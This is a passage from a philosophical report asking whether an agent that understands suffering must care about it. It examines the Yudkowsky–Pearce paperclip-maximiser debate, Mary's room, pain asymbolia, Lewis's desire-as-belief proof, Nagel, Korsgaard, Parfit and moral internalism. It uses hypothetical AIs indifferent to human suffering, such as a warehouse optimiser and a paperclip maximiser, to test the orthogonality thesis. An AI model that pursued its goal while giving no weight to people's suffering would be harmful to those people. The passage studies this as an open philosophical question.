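Yudkowsky's main reply was an account of how pain and pleasure work. He suggested that a creature driven by them has a model of itself, and that some elements of this model are opaque to it. These elements contain instructions to its brain to want or avoid certain things, but the creature can't see them as instructions, so it finds happiness compelling and can't say why.

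A paperclip maximiser could look inside these elements and represent both the instructions and the brain that carries them out. It could then work out how much Pearce would sacrifice to be happy and why he writes essays about consciousness. But it wouldn't have any circuits that carry out the same instructions, so it would feel no pull towards happiness. Similarly, an engineer can read a lift's control program and predict when the lift will go down without moving herself.

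Yudkowsky held that the maximiser had nothing left to understand, since nothing Pearce did would surprise it. Knowing something, in his sense, means narrowing down the possible states of the world. He thought it odd to define knowledge to include the experience the maximiser lacks, because that experience wouldn't improve any of its predictions. An agent that learns from evidence also isn't guaranteed to learn how agony feels, so Pearce can't assume that a machine will do so as it becomes very intelligent.

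Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce found this so hard to believe. On his account, Pearce uses the feeling of happiness to represent happiness, so when he imagines a maximiser that understands happiness without feeling it, the maximiser will always seem to be missing something, even if its model is complete. Yudkowsky added that someone who rejected the details should still hesitate, since nobody knows why happiness is so compelling. His example of understanding without sympathy was the villain of a novel he had written. He knew exactly why the man wanted to kill people, better than he could know any real killer's reasons, but felt no urge to kill anyone himself.

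Pearce argues that a machine without consciousness couldn't calculate what people will do from the physics of their brains, because the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. He accepts that physics completely describes how matter behaves, so the difficulty is practical. But people rarely predict behaviour from physics. A nurse can predict that morphine will quieten a patient, and Pearce himself says that nobody needs a theory of mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again. He expects such methods to fail when people reason and talk about their own experiences. That expectation is harder to defend now than in 2012, because language models discuss pain fluently, although they learned to do so from the writing of people who had felt it.

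People do seem to predict each other partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, which may be why Pearce's view is so natural. Commenting on an online excerpt from Pearce's essay, *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, G Gordon Worley III objected that the argument assumes a superintelligence would model others as humans do, with the same machinery it uses to model itself. Without that assumption, he saw no reason to expect empathy. A machine that keeps its model of others separate from its model of itself could model them just as accurately.

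### The dispute about the word

Some of the argument was about what "understand" means. One commenter told an ally of Pearce's that if understanding includes suffering when others suffer, the two sides agree about the facts and differ only about the word. Pearce replied that someone can want to know what a bat's echolocation feels like, and that this is a richer aim than prediction, whatever one thinks about ethics. He was right that the disagreement is about more than the word. But he also wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it", which is true by definition if he counts being disturbed as part of understanding.

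In this report's terms, Pearce and Yudkowsky could agree that predictive understanding doesn't guarantee concern. Pearce warns that an unconscious machine might turn the world's matter into suffering without any insight into what it was doing. The machines that worry Yudkowsky are therefore possible on Pearce's view too. Pearce wouldn't count them as full-spectrum superintelligences, but they could still turn people into paperclips. The two still disagree about whether an agent could also have phenomenal understanding of suffering and not care.

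A commenter put this question to Pearce by imagining a "cow-satan" that has studied the slaughter of cows for centuries, has virtually experienced being slaughtered, and knows better than any cow why cows don't want it. It still gives their preference zero weight. Pearce answered that such a being is impossible because the idea contains a hidden contradiction. His reply would be decisive if he could show the contradiction. It doesn't follow from the axioms of expected utility, so it has to come from the nature of the experience.

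Pearce's most specific attempt was a reply to a man who admitted enjoying burning ants with a magnifying glass. Pearce argued that the man had misrepresented the ants' panic, since panic isn't enjoyable to the one who feels it. He said that anyone who finds it enjoyable has let his own brain's opioids distort how he represents it. He compared this to electrical stimulation of the brain that makes everything seem funny, even your own child drowning.

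This confuses how the panic feels to the ant with how the man feels about it. The man could believe correctly that the panic is horrible for the ant and enjoy it for that reason, like Hume's malicious creature. The diagnosis also doesn't fit the indifferent agent, which takes no pleasure in the panic and so has no such feeling to distort its picture of it.

### By the same standard, have we understood paperclips?

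Pearce said that anyone undisturbed by torture hasn't understood it. Someone replied that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood the "ineffable appeal of paperclipping". If fully understanding a motive means being moved by it, this applies to every motive, including those we disapprove of. Yudkowsky similarly said that, on Pearce's definition of knowledge, he wouldn't count as knowing what it's like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser until he was himself compelled to make paperclips above all else.

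The first version of this objection has a flaw, which other commenters noticed. An ordinary paperclip maximiser feels nothing about paperclips, so there is no feeling for the rest of us to miss. The symmetry requires a conscious maximiser to which paperclips feel wonderful. One commenter thought that obsessive-compulsive disorder gives us some idea of what this might be like. Suppose I came to know exactly how paperclips feel to that maximiser. If knowing a feeling means being governed by it, I would have to start making paperclips. If I could know the feeling and still act as before, then the maximiser could know how agony feels and still act as before too.

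Pearce answered that the two cases differ because paperclips have no value of this kind. He had seen no evidence that any experience other than pleasure and pain matters in itself, and asked how anything could matter without them. A creature that got bliss from paperclips would be valuing the bliss, which has no special connection with paperclips. His best guess was that nature has "a single metric" of felt value, though he admitted he wasn't at all confident he knew what he was talking about.

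Pearce did offer some evidence. He notes that the opioid and dopamine systems behind pleasure and pain extend from flatworms to humans. In the exchange, he added that he knew of nobody who doesn't enjoy full activation of certain opioid receptors. He claimed that even masochists fit the pattern, because a drug that blocks opioids takes away their enjoyment.

These facts suggest that animals with a common ancestry have similar reward systems. To support Pearce's answer, the same would have to be true of minds without that ancestry, including artificial ones. He would also have to show that other experiences that seem to matter in themselves, such as curiosity or a sense of duty, either don't or are forms of pleasure and pain. Even then, he would have established only that pleasure and pain matter to whoever has them. Even if all animals want to escape their own pain, it doesn't follow that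 any of them wants to relieve a stranger's. Pearce makes a similar point when he warns that people can all seek happiness without seeking it for everyone, and gives Genghis Khan as an example.

His answer also implies, as he conceded to Yudkowsky, that if a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence more anguish than humans can feel, it would be entitled to put its own anguish first. It might then treat us exactly as an indifferent superintelligence would, even though it wasn't indifferent to our suffering.

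### What Mary learns

Yudkowsky's claim that nothing is left to understand conflicts with an argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In 1982 Jackson imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what it's like to see red. Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts.

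Many philosophers accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a further fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red. Others say she becomes acquainted with redness, much as someone who already knows a good deal about a city becomes acquainted with it by going there. Whichever is right, Mary's case shows that "nothing predictive is left out" is a safer claim than "nothing is left out". Yudkowsky needs only the safer claim, because the agent he describes learns in order to get paperclips.

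But suppose Jackson is right and the maximiser is missing a fact. Would learning that fact motivate it? Imagine Mary has never felt pain, and she stubs her toe on her way out of the room. While it hurts she wants it to stop, but the pain is enough to explain that. An hour later the pain has gone, but she still knows what it felt like. If that knowledge necessarily motivates, it should make her want to help the next person who stubs a toe, however little she cared about others before.

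Learning how suffering feels would probably make someone want to help if she was already kind, because she had always given some weight to other people's pain and now knows how bad it is. The warehouse program that subtracts 0.4 units of output for each point of suffering would change in the same way. If its estimate of how bad each point is rose tenfold, it would subtract 4 units per point and switch to the gentle pace. The same correction would not change the indifferent program's choice, because that program gives suffering a weight of zero. This would explain why people often become more sympathetic after a painful illness, without implying that knowledge of pain can create concern where there was none.

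Mary might also say that she finally sees why people avoid pain. That seems right, and she may now be better able to explain their behavior. But she has learned why people avoid their own pain, which need not move her to relieve it. Being able to imagine pain vividly need not move her to help either, since a torturer can use that ability as well as a nurse can.

Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, uses Jackson's argument to reach a different conclusion, that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge about what there is reason to do. He is arguing against the view that all of an agent's reasons depend on its existing motives. If he is right, an agent that has never felt pain may not know about some reasons for action, as well as not knowing how pain feels. Pearce could use this to argue that the maximiser is ignorant. To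 show that the missing knowledge would change its behaviour, he would also need to show that agents necessarily act on the reasons they know about.

### Sharing the pain itself

In the recent *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq tries to show that knowing a pain involves being moved by it. Atiq starts from Bertrand Russell's idea that perceiving a thing gives us a kind of knowledge of it that is distinct from believing truths about it. I know a headache in this way by having it. Suffering, for Atiq, involves a particular pain and a felt aversion to it, so to know Ben's suffering as directly as he does, Ann would have to experience both his pain and his aversion.

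Atiq then argues that nothing in an aversion marks it as belonging to a particular person. Hume made the stronger claim that when he looked inside himself, he found only perceptions and never a self that had them. Atiq asks only whether we can conceive of two people who share part of a brain and feel the same headache, each as their own. If we can, then Ann would feel Ben's aversion as hers, which is the same as being averse to his pain. She would necessarily have some motivation to relieve it, though other desires might prevent her from acting.

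Atiq grants that it may be impossible for anyone to be in Ann's position. Her knowledge also requires much more than phenomenal understanding as this report defines it. Someone who has had many toothaches may know what yours is like, but on Atiq's view she would still lack this direct acquaintance with it. The argument therefore leaves room for an agent that knows what suffering feels like and doesn't care. Ann's motivation in the argument also comes from the aversion she has taken over from Ben. Yudkowsky could accept that an agent which acquires a sufferer's aversion becomes averse, since he denied only that an agent has to acquire it to learn what it needs to know.

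It's also unclear whether Ann would be averse to Ben's pain or only to feeling it herself. When Ben wants his pain to stop, he doesn't need to distinguish between ending it and no longer feeling it, because the two happen together. Ann could stop feeling it by treating Ben, or by cutting the connection and leaving him in pain. If she would be equally content with either, his pain matters to her only instrumentally, as a child's crying does to someone who would settle for earplugs. A mirror-touch synaesthete has a similar choice, since she can shut her eyes.

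Atiq replies that cutting the connection would show a lack of intellectual courage, like refusing to believe an unwelcome truth. This gives Ann a reason to stay connected if she wants knowledge for its own sake. But a paperclip maximiser wants knowledge in order to make paperclips, so it would cut the connection as soon as doing so helped it make more.

One real case resembles that of Ann and Ben. A band of neural tissue joins the brains of the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, and when one is hurt, both cry. After a fall while sledging, however, Krista reported that she had felt her sister's pain but that it hadn't hurt her. Taken literally, this would mean she knew her sister's pain without being averse to it. Atiq thinks it more likely that the connection carried only part of the pain, or a milder version, and notes that according to their mother both girls did cry in the end. Atiq doesn't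 claim to know what the case shows, and a child's report of a single fall isn't enough to settle it.

### A sufferer inside the machine

An agent might contain suffering without any such connection. The commenter Kawoomba argued that a powerful enough paperclip maximiser could model a person almost perfectly, so that part of it would work the same way as the person's mind. If the person feels pain, that part should feel it too, unless two systems can work identically while only one of them is conscious. Kawoomba concluded that the maximiser itself feels pain, because we say a human is in pain even though only part of the brain produces it.

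The first step is open to doubt, because an accurate model needn't work like the thing it models. One reply gave an example from mathematics. A Goodstein sequence is a list of whole numbers, produced by a certain rule, that can climb to enormous values but always ends at zero. A program that calculates the whole sequence and reports the last number will therefore always give the same answer as one that simply prints zero. Likewise, a forecaster may find a shortcut that gives the right answer about a person in pain without reproducing what happens in that person.

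But shortcuts won't always exist, and an indifferent agent has no reason to look for one just to avoid creating a sufferer. Suppose the warehouse program has no formula for walkouts, so it simulates the workers in enough detail that the simulated workers feel what real ones would. It runs the next day a hundred times at each pace, counts the walkouts, chooses the hard pace as before and deletes the simulations.

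The simulated pain was causally relevant, since it made some of the workers walk out. But the part of the program that chooses received only a number, which a table of past frequencies could also have supplied. For the pain to count for its own sake, the program would also need a penalty for suffering, and running the simulation doesn't create one. One commenter compared the maximiser's moral knowledge to the words "suffering is wrong" painted on a rock, which wouldn't make the rock swerve to miss someone's head.

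The simulation also adds to the suffering in the world. Even if the program had chosen the gentle pace, it would first have put its simulated workers through a hundred days at the hard one. An indifferent agent might therefore do more harm the more accurately it modelled pain. A program that gave weight to suffering for its own sake would have a reason to accept a cruder forecast.

Another commenter, shminux, said that if he were designing a paperclip maximiser, he would use this arrangement, keeping the parts that model humans separate from the part that contains the goal. The maximiser could then consult a walled-off human emulation without any risk to its goal. He thought that some people with very little empathy already work roughly like this, though whether the comparison holds depends on what such people lack. He accepted that closely examining a suffering emulation might change an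 agent's goals, but saw no reason to think it must.

He also anticipated Pearce's best reply, that an experience behind a wall isn't the agent's own. A hospital building isn't in pain just because its patients are, and a maximiser with a sufferer inside it may have no more idea what suffering feels like than one that uses a table of frequencies. Shminux was willing to grant this, and called the wall a feature of good design. I think the reply succeeds against Kawoomba, because a simulated sufferer doesn't by itself give the maximiser phenomenal understanding.

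But the reply raises the question of what makes a pain the agent's own. If the pain must drive the agent's choices to count as its own, then it is true only by definition that no agent can feel its own pain and be unmoved. Pearce needs a test that doesn't depend on whether the pain drives choices. Perhaps a pain belongs to an agent if the agent can attend to it, describe it, remember it and reason from it. That test would leave open whether an agent could do all this and still not mind the pain.

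### Pain that its owner does not mind

Some people seem to notice their own pain without being moved by it. Patients with *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition usually caused by brain damage, say that a pinprick hurts but make little effort to avoid it, and some even smile. In 1948 C. D. Hawkes and Nicholas Gotten described similar reports from ten dying patients who had undergone lobotomies for intractable pain. After the operation, the patients said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Pain for Ethicists* mentions many published cases of patients who report pain without finding it unpleasant.

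If these patients are right about their own experience, a person can notice and report a pain without being motivated to end it. But philosophers disagree about what asymbolics feel. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Nikola Grahek argued that ordinary pain has a sensory part, which includes where it is and whether it burns or throbs, and an affective part, its unpleasantness. He thought that asymbolics keep only the sensory part. On his view, what they feel is so unlike ordinary pain that it no longer strikes them as a threat.

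Colin Klein (2015), in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows*, argued that Grahek had misdescribed the condition. Asymbolics also fail to react to other dangers, such as threatening gestures, and losing only the unpleasantness of pain wouldn't explain this. Klein proposed that they have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies. On his view, pain does motivate by its nature, but only in people who have that basic concern. The asymbolic's pain may be much like anyone else's, but his relation to his body has changed.

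Pearce can accept Grahek's account and reply that he was talking about agony, and that a sensation without any unpleasantness isn't agony. Kahane (2009) defends a related position in *Pain, dislike and experience*, arguing that even if pain that nobody dislikes isn't bad, the badness of ordinary pain may still come from how it feels rather than from our dislike of it. Asymbolia therefore doesn't refute the idea that suffering is bad by its nature.

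Klein's account is a bigger problem for Pearce, because it makes a pain's power to motivate depend on whether the one who feels it cares about their body. We can't assume that an artificial agent would care about its body, or about anything else that pain could warn it about. It might feel what we feel and have no more reason to stop than a patient with asymbolia has. The evidence for choosing between the two accounts comes from the behaviour and reports of a few brain-damaged patients, and a patient who still calls a pinprick "pain" may be using the word for a different sensation. I doubt that asymbolia can show that felt pain never has to motivate, but it does show that Pearce can't treat it as obvious that felt pain must.

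Even if Pearce is right that real agony always moves the one who has it, an agent that only remembers or imagines agony is in a different position. Most adults can remember a terrible toothache and still hear about a stranger's without doing anything. Pearce could plausibly reply that these memories are poor copies, since a remembered toothache hardly hurts. But if a copy is good enough only when it hurts as much as the original, his claim is just that an agent in agony wants its own agony to stop, which Yudkowsky never denied.

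## Whether judging suffering bad must move the judge

Someone who hears about a stranger's toothache and does nothing may still say that the stranger's pain is bad. If he means it, he believes that it would be better if the pain stopped, which is more than predicting that the stranger will groan or remembering what a toothache is like. Many philosophers think that nobody can believe this and remain completely unmoved. If they are right, an agent can be completely indifferent only if it never forms this belief, and it might be hard to prevent that in an agent clever enough to work out what is good and bad.

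### Belief and desire

Hume denied that a belief can move anyone to act by itself. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", and that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his own finger. David Lewis, in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), read the first remark as the claim that our actions serve our values according to our degrees of belief. On this reading, the "passions" include calm desires as well as violent ones, and reason is the faculty that regulates belief. In the expected-utility formula, reason can therefore correct the probabilities, P, but not the utilities, U.

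Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, connect this claim with Hume's general denial that distinct things are necessarily connected. If a belief and a desire are separate states of mind, even a perfectly rational person can have either without the other. That applies to the belief that pain is bad as much as to the belief that pain makes people shout. Hume would therefore accuse the walker who treads on a gouty foot of lacking humanity, but not of reasoning badly.

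Michael Smith gave the best-known modern argument for Hume's view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He distinguished beliefs from desires by what happens when they don't match the world. A dentist who believes her patient is numb should give up that belief when he yelps, but if she wants him to be numb, she keeps the desire and gives him another injection. Smith argued that having a goal means being in a state like this desire, which disposes a person to change the world to fit it. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and so must have a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it. Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) also defends the claim that nobody acts without a desire.

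But people do seem to act against all their desires. Lewis's earlier paper, *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), opens with a department that must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good. Lewis replied that you did have a desire, to hire the best candidate. He called it a "cold" desire because it lacked the enthusiasm you felt for Neiss, and held that cold desires can move us too.

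Thomas Nagel had already explained in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) why this kind of reply doesn't settle much. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us, but we arrive at others by thinking. If you want Meane appointed because you have concluded that it would be good, you have a desire, but your belief may have produced it. So the Humean needs to show not only that a desire is present whenever someone acts, but also that a belief about what is good can't require a desire the believer didn't already have.

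### A proof about desire and belief

Lewis thought he could prove this for one exact version of the opposing view. The *desire-as-belief* thesis says that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. For simplicity, Lewis treated goodness as all or nothing, and we can measure desire on a scale from 0 to 1. If V(A) is how much the agent values A's being true, and C gives her probabilities, then

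V(A) = C(A is good).

The thesis is meant to hold whatever a rational agent believes, so it must continue to hold as she learns things.

The proof also needs a fact about V. In the decision theory that Lewis used, the value of A is an average over the various ways in which A could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true. How likely A itself is makes no difference. Someone who wants rain for her garden values rain just as much once she hears it on the roof. Learning A therefore leaves V(A) unchanged. But according to the thesis, V(A) must then equal her new probability that A is good, which is C(A is good | A). Put together, these give

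C(A is good | A) = C(A is good).

So A and "A is good" must be independent. Learning that A is true can never change how likely it is that A is good, whatever else the agent believes.

A simple example shows how this can fail. Suppose a worker wonders whether the warehouse will close on Saturdays, and whether closing would be good. She considers the four possible combinations equally likely. Then a colleague who is always right tells her that the warehouse will close, or that closing would be good, or both. The next day she learns that it will close.

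| Possibility | At first | After the colleague's remark | After learning that it will close |
|---|---|---|---|
| It closes, and closing is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| It closes, and closing isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| It stays open, but closing would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| It stays open, and closing wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability that closing is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

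At first the two questions are independent, but the colleague's remark connects them. The probability that closing is good rises to 2/3, but the probability that it is good given that the warehouse closes stays at 1/2. If the thesis is true, the worker now values closing at 2/3, but will value it at only 1/2 once she learns that it will happen. Yet learning that something will happen isn't supposed to change how much she values it. To resolve this contradiction, Lewis kept the ordinary rule for updating probabilities and rejected the thesis.

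Hájek and Pettit point out that saying desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the gap can be very large. If the worker had at first thought there was a 1% chance that the warehouse would close and an independent 10% chance that closing would be good, her colleague's remark would have raised the second probability to about 92%. Learning that the warehouse would close would then have brought it back to 10%.

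Most of Lewis's critics have accepted that his argument is sound but tried to show that it matters less than it seems to. A common reply is that it doesn't refute more plausible versions of the opposing view. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced the thesis with a conditional one, that a rational agent values A as much as she believes that A is good *if it happens*. The worker would then value closing at 1/2 throughout. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains that Lewis answered by arguing that Price's proposal amounts to a different view, on which there is a single objective good and every rational agent values A by how likely that good is if A is true. Lewis called this a form of anti-Humeanism, but not the right form, and did not try to refute it.

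Campbell, unlike most critics, thinks the proof itself is unsound. He argues that if desire-as-belief is true, then the probability that closing is good must always equal the probability that things turn out well if the warehouse closes. The worker therefore can't divide her probabilities among the four cases as freely as the proof assumes. Campbell admits that Lewis could reply with an earlier theorem, which is meant to show that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. But philosophers dispute that theorem too.

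Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's result but point out that it assumes "A is good" means the same thing whatever the agent believes or wants. If "closing is good" means something like "I approve of closing", its content may change with the worker's state of mind, and the proof no longer applies because it needs a statement with a fixed meaning. On this reading, though, an agent can have beliefs about the good and still be indifferent to suffering. The warehouse program could call something good when it raises output, and its beliefs about the good would match its desires perfectly without giving suffering any weight. Hájek and Pettit think that objective theories of ethics can avoid Lewis's result in the same way, since what is right may depend partly on what the agent expects to happen. Such a theory could still require concern for suffering.

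*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) divides propositions into those about what happens and those about what is good. If an agent treats the two kinds as independent and learns only about what happens, desire-as-belief causes no problem for her. The colleague's remark causes a problem because it is about both. Bradley and List argue that after such a remark we should no longer expect V(A) to stay the same when the agent learns A. The worker had come to think that closing was probably good partly because its being good might be what made the remark true. Once she knows that the warehouse will close, the remark gives her no reason to think that closing is good, so it is natural for her to want it less.

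Other ways around the result change more of the theory. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both sides should accept that a rational person wants things in proportion to their *expected goodness*, which is consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, refute every version of desire-as-belief with only two levels of goodness, and they do so without assuming that learning A leaves its value unchanged. They find that versions with more levels can be consistent, provided the content of claims about value isn't fixed. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that the anti-Humean could either limit the result to impossibly idealised agents or adopt a form of causal decision theory, which weighs what an act would bring about rather than what it is evidence for.

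Even if Lewis's assumptions are all correct, his theorem rules out only a desire that rises and falls in step with a belief. Beliefs could still motivate in another way. Someone could hold that whoever is confident that A is good must want A at least a little, and that people can also want A without being confident that it is good. The worker could then keep the same mild desire for Saturday closing while her confidence that it is good fell from 92% to 10%, which is consistent with the theorem.

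Lewis's theorem gives no reason to reject the view that every rational agent must want the same objective good. This view matters most for the indifferent agent because, if it is true and an end to suffering is part of that good, no rational agent is indifferent to suffering. The theorem's failure to refute the view is not a reason to believe it, but Nagel and Korsgaard tried to give one.

### Other people's pain as a reason

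Nagel's argument begins with prudence. I have a reason today to buy food for tomorrow, even if I'm not hungry now. I can see this just by recognizing that tomorrow is as real as today and that I will be the one who is hungry. Nagel thought that someone who could see no reason to prepare for tomorrow would be failing to regard the present as just one time among others. He argued that altruism similarly depends on regarding myself as just one person among others, all equally real. To do that, I have to be able to think about my own situation from the outside, as I would about anybody's.

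Suppose someone treads on the walker's foot. When the walker thinks, "There is a reason for that man to move", he accepts a justification for ending the pain. Nagel argued that the walker must be able to make the same judgement about himself impersonally, as a judgement about someone whose foot hurts, and that it must keep its practical force when he does. The judgement then applies to anyone whose foot hurts, including the man whose toes the walker is about to crush. If it has force for the walker only while he thinks of the foot as *his*, his personal and impersonal views of himself are split. Nagel compared this split to solipsism, the belief that only oneself is real.

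This is the nearest any of these philosophers comes to charging the indifferent agent with inconsistency. An egoist can resist the charge by denying that the outside view requires so much. A chess player can judge that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen without seeing any reason to help him do it. In the same way, the walker can judge from the outside that everyone, himself included, has a reason to protect their own feet. Nagel later gave up the claim that every reason has to be a reason for everyone, although in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he still held that anyone's pain gives everyone some reason to want it to stop.

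The argument applies even less to the warehouse program. Nagel's walker gets into difficulty because he already thinks that his own pain justifies something. The program has no pain and never claims that anyone has a reason to act for its sake, so it has no personal point of view that could differ from an impersonal one.

Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are. She imagined that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. If you understand the language, you can't help hearing this as a reason to stop rather than as mere noise. Korsgaard says you can go on, but not in the way you did before, because you now have to ignore something you recognise as a reason. She argued that we also learn from an animal's cry of pain that there is a reason to change its condition,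 and that a person who pities the animal is perceiving that reason.

Korsgaard supported this with an argument about what acting requires. A person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, she has to rely on some conception of herself, perhaps as a nurse, a mother or a citizen. Korsgaard argued that these identities matter to us only because we are human beings who need some such identity in order to live and act. She concluded that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing her own humanity and, since reasons are public, the humanity of other people as well.

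Korsgaard charges the tormentor with irrationality because he fails to live up to commitments he can't avoid having. On her account, his wrongdoing is part of the same failure. The charge depends on his being a reflective creature who needs to endorse his impulses before he acts on them. A machine that takes whichever action has the highest expected output doesn't need to endorse anything. It could hear the stranger's question, work out that she wants it to stop, predict what she will do next and carry on tormenting her. Korsgaard could reply that such a machine doesn't really act, because acting requires reflection. That reply would save her theory from the counterexample without making the stranger any better off.

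### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit argued that a pattern of concern can be irrational even if it involves no false belief and no contradiction. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who would rather have agony on a future Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt much more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He doesn't believe that pain feels any different on a Tuesday, and when Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain in the normal way. Parfit said that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and that this is irrational.

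Most people agree with Parfit about this man. If Parfit is right, some final preferences are open to rational criticism, and Hume was wrong about the scratched finger. The philosopher Sharon Street replied (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009) that if we tried harder to imagine someone who held this attitude coherently all his life, he would seem very strange to us, but not mistaken. She thinks a person's reasons for acting depend on what that person already values, so she and Parfit disagree about the question the example was meant to settle.

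Even if Parfit is right that it is irrational not to care about one's own pain on future Tuesdays, the same may not be true of ignoring other people's pain. Part of what is wrong with Parfit's man seems to be that he will regret his choice. On Monday he would pay £1 to swap mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. Once the agony began, he would pay £100 to stop it and have the mild pain on Wednesday instead, so he would be £101 poorer and still face the mild pain. The walker who treads on another man's gouty foot will have no such regret, because the person who objects will be someone else. The walker can give the other man's pain no weight before, during and after the event.

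The Tuesday man also draws an arbitrary line, as do some people who ignore others' suffering. Parfit also imagined a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of him and not at all about anyone farther away. It would be very odd to rush to help a burned child at 1,700 yards and feel nothing about one at 1,800. But an egoist draws the line between himself and everyone else, and that line is much harder to call arbitrary. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the difference between one person and another was real and fundamental, and he never found an argument that would make a consistent egoist care about people in general.

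Parfit used this difficulty to challenge egoists, who hold that I should care equally about all times in my life but needn't care equally about all people. If *who* suffers can affect my reasons, he asked, why can't *when*? An egoist who takes this question seriously might decide to care impartially about everyone. He might instead decide that only his present aims give him reasons, and stop caring about his own future unless he happens to want to. Parfit's comparison makes egoism look unstable, but it doesn't determine which of these views the egoist should adopt.

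The indifferent program cares about nobody's pain on any day, so unlike an egoist or the Tuesday man, it doesn't draw a line between pain that matters to it and pain that doesn't. The Tuesday man cares about pain on the other six days of the week, which makes his indifference to it on Tuesdays look arbitrary. To call the program irrational, Parfit needs the further claim that agony gives every agent a reason to prevent it, whatever that agent already cares about. He believed this, and he may have been right, but the example of the Tuesday man can't establish it because that man already cares about pain.

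### Internalism and the amoralist

Moral internalism is about agents who say they are acting wrongly, which none of the agents in the last few pages has done. In the strong version, a sincere moral judgement always comes with some motivation to act on it. Internalists point out how odd it would be for someone to say, "I quite see that I ought to help him, but why would that make any difference to what I do?" We would wonder whether she understood the word "ought".

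The standard counterexample is the *amoralist*, who has an excellent theoretical grasp of morality but doesn't care about it. Suppose the walker is a professor of ethics. He can explain exactly why it is wrong to tread on gouty toes, and he gives his students good advice about their own lives, but he treads on the toes without reluctance. *Externalists* say that he sincerely judges his act to be wrong, and that most of us are moved by such judgements only because we also want to do the right thing.

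Strong internalists can accept that the professor exists but deny that he makes sincere moral judgements. R. M. Hare thought such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong. Others think he hasn't fully mastered the word. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compared such a person to someone blind from birth who applies colour words correctly with the help of a machine. We might well hesitate to say that she has the concept of red, even if she reliably picks out ripe tomatoes, and an internalist hesitates for a similar reason to say that the professor has the concept of wrong. Externalists can reply that colour is a poor comparison, because seeing red involves a special experience and there is no agreed equivalent for judging an act wrong.

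Many internalists hold only a conditional version of the view, because ordinary people sometimes lose their motivation without losing their moral beliefs. A woman with severe depression may know that she ought to visit a sick friend and feel no inclination to go. *Conditional internalism* allows for her case by holding that a moral judgement motivates anyone who meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. But this makes internalism much less useful for arguing that a machine must be moved by its moral judgements, because nobody has shown that a paperclip maximiser, for example, would have to be psychologically normal.

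Smith's own view combines conditional internalism with the Humean theory of motivation. He thought that to judge an act right is to believe, roughly, that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act is, according to Smith, irrational by her own standards. This criticism applies only to an agent that has made the judgement. Smith also hoped that fully rational people would all want the same things, which would mean that everyone ought to care about suffering, but he didn't claim to have proved that they would. The warehouse program has no beliefs about what it would want if it were fully rational, so it wouldn't be inconsistent even if they did.

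Smith's best argument against externalism concerns people who change their minds. When a good person becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong, she usually starts to want to stop. The externalist has to explain this by her general desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that good people care directly about animals or their friends, not only about doing what is right. But this argument, too, is about people who are already good, so it doesn't show whether an agent that has only ever cared about output would start to care about anything else because it reached a moral conclusion.

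### Would a superintelligence have to be moral?

Internalism would matter a great deal to the future of artificial intelligence if a sufficiently intelligent machine were bound to discover moral truths and then act on them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström examined this possibility in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), as one of several challenges to Bostrom's account of machine motivation. He returned to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

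Müller and Cannon had asked why a superintelligent machine built to win at Go would think of killing everyone to improve its chances but never notice that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replied that it depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, and an intelligent machine will correctly avoid the conclusion that it is. If it means "adds more suffering than pleasure to the world", the machine may well see that killing everyone is bad in this sense and have no reason to care. For the thought to change what the machine does, "bad" has to refer to something that doesn't depend on the machine's goals and that still moves the machine. Häggström's argument shows what this would take:

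1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
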